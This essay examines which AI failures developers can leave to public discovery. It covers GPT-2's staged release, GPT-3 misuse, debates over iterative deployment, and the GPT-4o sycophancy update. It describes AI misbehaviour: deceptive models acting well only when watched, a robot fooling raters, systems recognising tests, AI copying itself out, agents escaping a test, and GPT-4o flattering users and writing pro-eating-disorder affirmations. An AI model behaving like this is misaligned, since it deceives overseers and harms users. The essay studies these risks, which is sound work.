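# Which AI failures can be left to public discovery

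## How public release is used to find faults in AI models

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI models to users and making each one safer based on what happened with the last. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has made it a stated principle. The argument for it is that a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, will respond to almost anything a user types, and testers can try only a small fraction of those inputs before release. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that staff cannot predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use has to be part of making it safe. The company still tests its models before release, and it spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it.

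When a developer relies on public release to find faults, users or third parties are exposed to each fault before the developer knows about it. Many faults do little harm, and what the developer learns from them justifies it. Others may be too harmful to allow even once, and it is hard to tell before release which faults are which.

### From release to repair

A full cycle has six steps: release, failure, notice, diagnosis, fix and repair of the harm.

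A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI first opened GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to a small group of testers, and in 2023 it described its general practice as release to a steadily broadening group. A failure occurs when the model does something harmful by itself or when a person uses it to do harm. Someone responsible then has to notice the failure, through usage records, complaints or press reports. The detection delay is the time between the failure's first occurrence and its discovery by someone responsible. Diagnosis means working out what caused the failure. The fix may be a retrained model, a new filter, a changed rule for users, a closed account or the withdrawal of the model. Repair means helping the people already harmed, where possible, by refunding them, correcting a falsehood or deleting their data.

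Fixing a fault in a model protects only future users and does not repair the harm already done. OpenAI's published accounts of iterative deployment contain much about fixes but very little about repairing harm.

Diagnosis can also show that a plausible safeguard has little effect. Before OpenAI had much experience of misuse, it capped the length of text that GPT-3 would produce. It was worried about long misleading articles, which past propaganda campaigns had paid people to write. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

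### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known early decision about release was to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), when it announced the model on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that staff had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The company instead released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could rebuild the full model anyway. It hoped that withholding the model would allow time for discussion.

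Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response of academics in the field as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its plan "staged release". It would publish a family of models of increasing size and pause after each one. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, outside partners studied versions that the public did not yet have. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies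 looked at what extremists could do with the model, and teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could still change its plan to release the full model.

OpenAI saw no sign of either. By November the Cornell team had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four ideologies. In August OpenAI had said that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company reported "no strong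 evidence" of actual misuse, only some talk about spam and phishing.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because people who download a model run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot watch them. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that it could not be aware of all threats. It also could not withdraw a version after releasing it. Evidence of harm in June would have been a reason to hold back the 774-million-parameter version, but people had already downloaded the 355-million-parameter one. Staged release did give OpenAI a chance to stop before releasing a larger version, and that was probably enough for a model as weak as GPT-2.

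### What misuse of GPT-3 looked like

OpenAI changed its method of release with GPT-3. Starting in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and allowed outside developers to send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The company could now see how customers used the model and could cut off their access.

OpenAI's 2022 report on those two years is the best early evidence that releasing a model reveals problems that planning misses. OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had built its rules and detection systems around dangers such as misleading political content and malicious software written with Codex, its model for computer code. Staff then detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a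 much wider range of purposes. Some used it to produce spam promoting dubious medical products, and others to play out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. Standard academic tests were of limited help because they often did not reflect the misuse the company met in practice.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The count covers only the misuse that OpenAI caught, and OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. The examples are also mild. Medical spam does harm, but a company and most of the recipients can survive its being discovered late. Two years of such lessons show that developers guess badly about which misuse will be common, but they are little evidence of how much harm a wrong guess does when the misuse is grave.

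### The 2025 statement and Brundage's objection

In March 2025 OpenAI made the practice a stated principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all the mental work that a person can, might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI comes as a sudden jump, and the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. In a "continuous" world, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it used to hold the first view, which was the reason for its caution over GPT-2, and that it now holds the second. According to a report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still defending the approach in November 2026 as the only known way to make the technology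 safe.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and had worked on the release of GPT-2, rejected this account. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the statement but said the GPT-2 passage rewrote history. Brundage said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that no part of the decision depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

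The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The February announcement gives spam, impersonation and fake news as reasons for caution, all misuses of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's version also has some support. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was therefore partly a rehearsal for AGI. But rehearsing for AGI doesn't require believing that it will arrive suddenly, and the record doesn't fully support the 2025 statement on that point.

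The disagreement matters because it affects who bears the burden of proof. If caution over GPT-2 was a mistake based on a theory since discarded, the next person who urges delay has to produce strong evidence of danger first. Brundage feared this outcome, in which the company keeps shipping unless someone can show overwhelming evidence of imminent harm. If the caution was instead reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary, it was a minor drawback worth accepting again.

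Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. Experience with one model protects users of the next only to the extent that the two are similar. OpenAI described insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

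OpenAI also limited this principle, writing that the risks of some future model may become unacceptable even relative to the benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to develop. For hard trade-offs, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its risk criteria. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that public release is the wrong way to discover some failures, but disagree about how many and about who has the burden of proof.

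### Five questions that set the cost

When people first discover a failure in use, the harm depends on how bad a single event is, whether anyone can undo it, how soon someone notices, whether the developer can withdraw the model, and who bears the loss.

Severe harms are often irreversible, but a harm can be one without the other. An accounting error may involve a lot of money and still be recoverable, meaning that people can stop the harm and largely make up the losses. A death and the publication of a secret are both irreversible, even if they affect few people.

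How quickly a developer notices a failure depends on what it is looking for and whether the failure leaves traces. Spam from a paying account, for example, shows up in the records. OpenAI's early detection system was aimed at political manipulation, and the company admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how the developer released it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use and revoke access. Once people can download the model, the developer can hardly track misuse, and users can more easily disable the safeguards, the measures that prevent or detect harmful use. A developer cannot recall a model with open weights, whose parameters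 anyone may download. It can also lose control of a hosted model if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

The harm from a release often falls on people who had no say in it, such as the target of a phishing message who may never have heard of the model, even though it is the developer who learns from the failure. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI would reply that the public also gets the benefits, and time to adapt. But a company that bears a small part of the damage will judge a release more favourably than the people who bear the rest. Researchers disagree about the company's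 responsibility to those people. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of specialists in language processing held that developers are ethically responsible for later misuse of a system they release.

### A simple cost model

A formula can show how these factors combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real incidents:

C = (1 − r) × h × (1 + v × T)

C is the total cost of a failure that people discover in use. The loss from one event is h, and r is the share of that loss that someone later repairs or compensates. Further events occur at a rate of v per day until the fix arrives, T days after the first event. In the last bracket, 1 is the first event and v × T is the number of later events.

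A cheap, frequent fault might cost $10 per event, with refunds and corrections recovering 90% of that. If 1,000 more events happen each day and the fix takes four days, the unrecovered cost is 0.1 × $10 × (1 + 4,000), or $4,001. A rare catastrophe might cost $100 billion, none of it recoverable. If further events happen at a rate of 0.001 per day (about one every three years) and the fix also takes four days, the cost is $100 billion × 1.004, or $100.4 billion.

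| Days from first event to fix | Cheap, frequent fault | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,001 | $100.4 billion |
| 1 | $1,001 | $100.1 billion |
| 0 | $1 | $100 billion |

A faster fix reduces only v × T. For the minor fault, that term is nearly all of the harm, so a developer who responds in one day instead of four prevents three quarters of it. For the catastrophe, an instant fix prevents only 0.4% of the harm, because the first event happens before anyone can respond. Only work done before the release can make that event less likely or less severe.

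The formula assumes that events occur at a steady rate, but misuse can spread once people hear that it works. It adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, and it puts a price on harms such as deaths, which many people would refuse to price. It also leaves out the value of what the developer learns. With open weights, T may have no end, because people can keep running the faulty version after the developer publishes a better one.

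It also assumes that the failure occurs, but a developer deciding on a release can only estimate how likely it is. Suppose a laboratory test costs $10,000 and reliably catches either fault in time. For the cheap fault, the test costs more than it saves even if the failure is certain, because letting users find the fault costs $4,001. For the catastrophe, a one-in-10,000 chance makes the expected loss about $10 million, a thousand times the price of the test.

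## The argument that trial and error fails for the worst risks

When the first event does nearly all the harm, as in the catastrophe of the cost model, a quick fix afterwards saves almost nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, drew the same conclusion about threats to humanity's survival, and AI researchers have since built on it. Put together, their argument runs like this:

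1. People learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and correct its cause before it happens again.
2. Some failures of advanced AI would leave nobody to learn from them, or would do more harm than any lesson is worth.
3. Smaller failures may not give a usable warning before one of these happens.
4. Preventing such a failure in advance costs less than risking it.
5. Developers should therefore prevent these failures by work done before release, and should not wait to see them in use.

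Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first step. Critics mostly reply that small failures will give warning of large ones, or that forbidding trials also does harm.

### Failures with no second try

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An "endurable" disaster may be terrible, but people can recover from it or cope with it. A "terminal" one kills its victims or permanently ruins their prospects. An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity. It would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by going through many of them. Nobody can learn to manage extinction that way, so Bostrom called for foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention.

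Trial and error fails for extinction almost by definition. It is harder to say how far the argument extends to disasters that leave survivors. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind extends it to some of these in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its plan for avoiding "severe harm". The paper defines severe harm as any incident large enough to significantly harm humanity, but leaves the exact threshold open. Existential disasters are clearly above it, and harms that already happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, are below it. The paper leaves the cases in between to society and its tolerance for risk.

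A fatal crash is irreversible for the person who dies, but other people can still find the cause and change the cars. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't stop trial and error from working, although it is a strong reason to ask whether the victim agreed to the trial. The survivors of a disaster that killed millions could also learn a great deal. The case against waiting for such a disaster depends on a value judgement about whether the deaths outweigh the lesson, which most people would find easy to make. The argument about extinction doesn't depend on that judgement, because no one would be left to learn anything.

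For most other risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", a staged release much like OpenAI's. They reject it for severe harms because developers cannot wait for such harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them. Their example is the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not safely test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

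AI developers are in a worse position than those physicists, who had equations for nuclear reactions, because no comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes verifying the safety of highly capable AI as an unsolved problem that may remain so for the foreseeable future. Developers can still experiment, and DeepMind's plan depends on this. Its staff try to misuse their own models in ways that stand in for real harm without causing any. How much these tests reveal depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real harm.

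Korzekwa also argued that an AI could do serious harm while its developer is still testing it, for example by copying itself to outside computers. Safety checks just before release would come too late to prevent that kind of failure.

### How a fault can stay out of sight

Second, learning requires that somebody notices the error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) started from the loop that engineers use in most fields, in which they try a design, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. He reasoned that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the ways the loop can break.

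Two of these were already widely discussed. In a fast takeoff, AI abilities rise so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try. In deceptive misalignment, a model with aims of its own behaves well to mislead the people checking it, so they see no sign of a problem. Wentworth considered both dangerous but thought the loop could fail more reliably for ordinary reasons.

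One reason trial and error fails is that people reward hiding problems. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have the same trouble as before, and more and more faults go unnoticed. He argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards behaviour that people rate highly, has the same effect. It rewards good behaviour and any fault that the raters overlook.

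Korzekwa cites an early case from OpenAI. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people judging it.

Wentworth called RLHF the only alignment method he knew of that makes problems less visible. That is probably too harsh, since OpenAI's researchers did spot the robot's trick, and the same kind of training removes many faults that people can see. A developer who sees only half of a model's faults can still work on that half. Wentworth accepted that RLHF would fix some problems in the short term but worried about those that remained. Having fewer faults left is an improvement when the faults are minor, but when one could be catastrophic, it matters a great deal whether that one remains.

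He also considered the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He answered that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. If so, the fact that humanity has survived badly run companies and governments is poor evidence about what happens when technology is more powerful.

A fault can also escape notice because nobody thinks to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator he can build in his garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb, and the AI did not mention that it would be easy. The public is often better than a laboratory at raising questions that the developer missed, as OpenAI found when customers used GPT-3 to write medical spam. In the fusion example, though, the public would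 discover the problem when somebody built a bomb, and by then it would be too late to withdraw the plans.

Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can judge its answer. Wentworth described a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual that lets him see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Someone who knows little about software faces a milder version of this problem when hiring a programmer.

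Some faults take decades to show. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth pointed out that only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed the damage. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because lead was already known to be poisonous when companies began adding it to fuel. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) reported that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence on lead and asbestos took even longer. Trial and error did eventually lead governments to restrict all three, but very late, and people were exposed in the meantime.

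Wentworth's last example comes from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote is easy to check, but they can't learn that way whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. If people keep improving what they can measure, it becomes a worse guide to what they care about. For example, police bring down the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Wider release does little to help with such a fault when the developer judges the model by its users' approval, since that approval is the faulty measure.

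### Whether a smaller failure comes first

Even if a catastrophe would come too late to learn from, smaller failures of the same kind might come first and give people time to act. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued this about the misuse of AI for hacking and for biological or chemical attacks. He considered the stakes relatively low, at least for models that a developer hosts and can withdraw, because small-scale misuse would probably occur and be noticed before large-scale misuse.

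Simple arithmetic can test this. Suppose that precursors, the smaller failures, are s times as frequent as catastrophes, and that the developer notices a share d of them. For every catastrophe there are then ds noticed precursors on average. If events of both kinds occur independently and at constant rates, the chance that a noticed precursor comes before the first catastrophe is

ds / (ds + 1)

If there are 99 precursors per catastrophe and all of them are noticed, 99 of every 100 events are warnings, so the chance that a warning comes first is 99%. The table shows how this chance falls when precursors are rarer or harder to notice.

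| Share of precursors noticed | 99 precursors per catastrophe | 9 precursors per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 90% |
| One in 10 | 91% | 47% |
| One in 100 | 50% | 8% |

The reply holds up fairly well if small failures are common. A developer who misses nine tenths of them still has a 91% chance of a warning, but the chance of no warning has risen from 1% to about 9%. Those odds would be excellent for a billing error but are poor for a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the developer keeps the model available until either a warning or a catastrophe arrives, the expected loss is about $9 billion.

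The frequencies in the table are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for AI. Scientists can estimate the frequencies of some natural hazards. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists work out the chance of an impact large enough to wipe out a species, but that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

The assumptions behind the formula can also fail, most obviously because attackers hide. Careless amateurs may cause most of the visible incidents while a skilled group prepares quietly and strikes once. Fixing the weaknesses the amateurs exploited might not stop that group. Stein-Perlman recognized this limit himself when he responded to OpenAI's suggestion of judging its safeguards partly by how often people had got past them in earlier releases. He replied that this record is weak evidence about the risk from a sophisticated team that repeatedly defeats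 the safeguards on a new model, and that it makes no sense as evidence where misuse by even one team would be unacceptable.

A model may also behave well only when someone is watching. Korzekwa recounts an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation appeared, Ofria's system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off for a while, then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. These were simple programs that could not intend to deceive anyone, so selection alone can produce this result when the test differs from normal conditions. Stein-Perlman feared that a more capable model might take harmful actions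 so rarely that none would occur during testing. If each of those few actions is catastrophic, there will be no smaller ones to notice first.

The rates may also change from one version to the next. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may also be too weak to cause the precursor. If the next version can cause both, the old version's clean record is no evidence about the new one. The formula assumes constant rates, so it applies at best to a single version in stable conditions.

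Shah and colleagues expect large jumps in general ability to be unusual while the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. This assumption, which they call "approximate continuity", lets them test their methods on each generation of models and put off the most speculative risks until there is more evidence. But it does not limit how much can change in a year. They think AI could plausibly automate research and speed up its own development, which would leave very little time to notice problems and react.

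OpenAI's 2025 statement also relied on continuous progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a reply the same year, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. The reply, which gives its author's views and not the whole institute's, points out that "continuous" does not mean slow. OpenAI expected AI to begin, within a few years, changing the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. Even if every step were predictable, developers might not have time to learn from one before taking the next.

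A warning is also useless unless someone acts on it in time. Suppose catastrophes occur once in 1,000 days on average, and agreeing on a fix and carrying it out takes 180 days. The chance that no catastrophe happens in those 180 days is e^(−180/1000), or about 84%. If there are 99 precursors per catastrophe and a developer notices one in ten, the developer has a 91% chance of getting a warning before a catastrophe. The chance of getting that warning and also finishing the fix in time is 91% × 84%, or about 76%.

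People may also dismiss the first few warnings because the harm was small. If the same developer ignores nine noticed precursors and acts on the tenth, all ten have to come before the first catastrophe, and the chance of that is about 38% even if the fix is instant. The attack by AI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 may be a precursor, and its value as a warning depends on what developers do about it. Even a quick response may fail if the model's weights are open.

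### What it costs to forbid a trial

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent years defending trial and error against demands for safety in advance. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated 1 April, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that forbidding any trial without a guarantee of safety would stop everything new, and that the steam engine would have failed such a test. People make technology safer by correcting its errors, he wrote, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that something will do no harm is extremely expensive because the imaginable dangers are endless. Refusing a technology also harms people. If a country pays more for energy to avoid nuclear power, poor people bear much of the burden, in their health as well as their income.

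Wildavsky developed the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasted anticipation, or preventing harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. He usually preferred resilience. He argued, in Contemporary Thinkers' summary, that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Withholding an AI model may likewise deprive people of benefits, such as a medical discovery the model would have helped to make, and nobody would know who had lost them.

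Wildavsky did not apply this to every danger. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his letter the next year, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. This proposal is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion if the list of forbidden trials stays short.

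They disagree more about how to choose what goes on the list. The sociologist Short (1990) reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and reported that it recommends resilience except where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. AI catastrophes are hard to predict, so by that rule society should rely on recovering from them. The rule fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

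Wildavsky's case also depends on keeping trials small. Short quotes him as saying that people must "sample the unknown in small doses", and describes his view that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. This works only if a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others. Giving a few hundred testers early access to a model is a small dose. When a developer releases the same model to millions of people at once, a fault in it reaches all of them, so the resulting failures are not independent.

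Two of Short's other criticisms also apply well to AI. He said Wildavsky added up benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who benefited and who was harmed. Vague promises of future benefit are unlikely to reassure people who may be hurt by others' errors. Short also said Wildavsky assumed that companies' short-term interests fit with the kind of trial and error that improves safety. According to Short, researchers who checked this assumption had rarely found it to be true.

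Even so, Wildavsky was right that precaution can do harm, and DeepMind's researchers agree. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": precautions against a danger nobody has seen yet rest on thin evidence, so they are more likely to backfire. They cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. They compromise by working now on severe risks that arise from abilities they can foresee, and leaving others, such as the novel dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), until more evidence is available. This approach depends on progress being roughly continuous, because waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger.

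In the 1980s, Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene-splicing research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that it had done badly, but they found no catastrophe and a more sensible process than they had expected. Regulators had tried to guard against the worst outcomes, had sometimes assumed the worst, and had tested for dangers instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. In the 1970s, people feared that gene splicing would start new epidemics. Thousands of experiments followed without any known harm to health, and by 1988 the burden of proof had moved to the critics. Morone and Woodhouse accepted that luck might explain part of this record, and that some cancers might not yet have appeared. But the gene-splicing case suggests that limited experiments can build trust in a feared technology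 before anyone has proved it harmless.

MIRI's essay argues that the burden of proof should start with the developer. If a company says it is building something far more intelligent than people, does not know how to control it and thinks it could cause human extinction, the company has to show that it won't. The essay compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. It argues that scientists can reason from existing evidence and don't have to run an experiment that may kill everyone. It cites the powerful advantage that more intelligent species have had over less intelligent ones, and the extinction of many large animals around the time humans reached their regions. This evidence makes the fear reasonable, but an analogy with other species cannot establish the probability of an AI catastrophe or which model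 would be the first dangerous one.

Wildavsky's objection still applies here, because no developer could meet a demand for proof that AI will never cause a disaster. It is more workable to demand evidence about the particular model up for release. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" case, in which the developer argues from tests that a model could not cause severe harm even if it, or someone using it, tried to. A developer can make that case for a weak model without proving anything about AI in general. Making the case becomes harder as models improve, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues warned that developers might soon be unable to make it for misaligned models.

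## The GPT-4o flattery update: a fault withdrawn within days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that a model praises or agrees with its user more than the facts justify. Users complained straight away, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release. The episode is probably the best argument for leaving some failures for the public to discover, although some of OpenAI's own testers had already felt that something was wrong.

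OpenAI first explained briefly, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to users' immediate reactions. On 2 May it published a much longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had found the first account thin, but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

### How the update was trained

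Each update to GPT-4o starts from a base model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI first trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, appeals to users, and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

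The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

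OpenAI believed something similar had happened. In its view, the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when they assessed it separately, so the combination may have caused the problem.

The model's instructions may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. According to the hacker, the prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe".

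### What the checks found

OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on the model's behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and other tests covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

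The company then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that this version, which staff called HH, did best of several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

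OpenAI wrote that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had opened an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the release.

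OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The new reward signal and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, so the test was poorly suited to catching a fault that came from rewarding approval.

A later experiment suggests that this problem is general. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University studied 2,405 people, some of whom talked with a flattering AI about a personal conflict. As Jason Lee (2026) reported in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a single conversation with the flattering AI left people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. A developer who sees only ratings and return visits would therefore mistake flattery for an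 improvement.

### How the fault came to light

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

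Staff watched the early feedback for two days, and by Sunday they agreed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the first users received the update.

The fault was easy to discover partly because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Nobody needed technical skill to recognise it, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small fraction of them could produce a great many reports. OpenAI also hosted the model and still had an earlier version, which it could restore for everyone. For the most part, this was the frequent, low-harm kind of fault in the cost model, where a quick fix prevents most of the damage. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology,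 had failed just as conspicuously in February 2023, when it made threats in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

Public complaints also gave OpenAI information that its ratings did not. Users may well press thumbs-up when ChatGPT compliments them, but they can see that its praise for a stranger's joke is absurd. That may be why trial users liked HH but the wider public ridiculed it within a weekend. Wentworth and Christiano had worried about faults that improve the measure a developer relies on. This was such a fault, and wide release exposed it because people talked to each other about it.

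Some of the harm was more than trivial, however. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could fuel anger, reinforce negative emotions and encourage impulsive actions. Restoring the old model could not undo a decision someone had already made on ChatGPT's advice, such as quitting a job. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any effort to find people who had acted on such answers, so the extent of the harm over those five days is unknown.

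### Whether OpenAI needed the public to find it

OpenAI could have found the fault without releasing the update to everyone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. One expert told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

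In OpenAI's defence, testers' impressions are often wrong, and a company that stopped every update because a few people felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease without cancelling the update. It was a reason to spend a few days writing test conversations in which users had bad ideas, and to check whether HH praised those ideas more than the previous version did. The public's main contribution was enough evidence to outweigh the favourable numbers.

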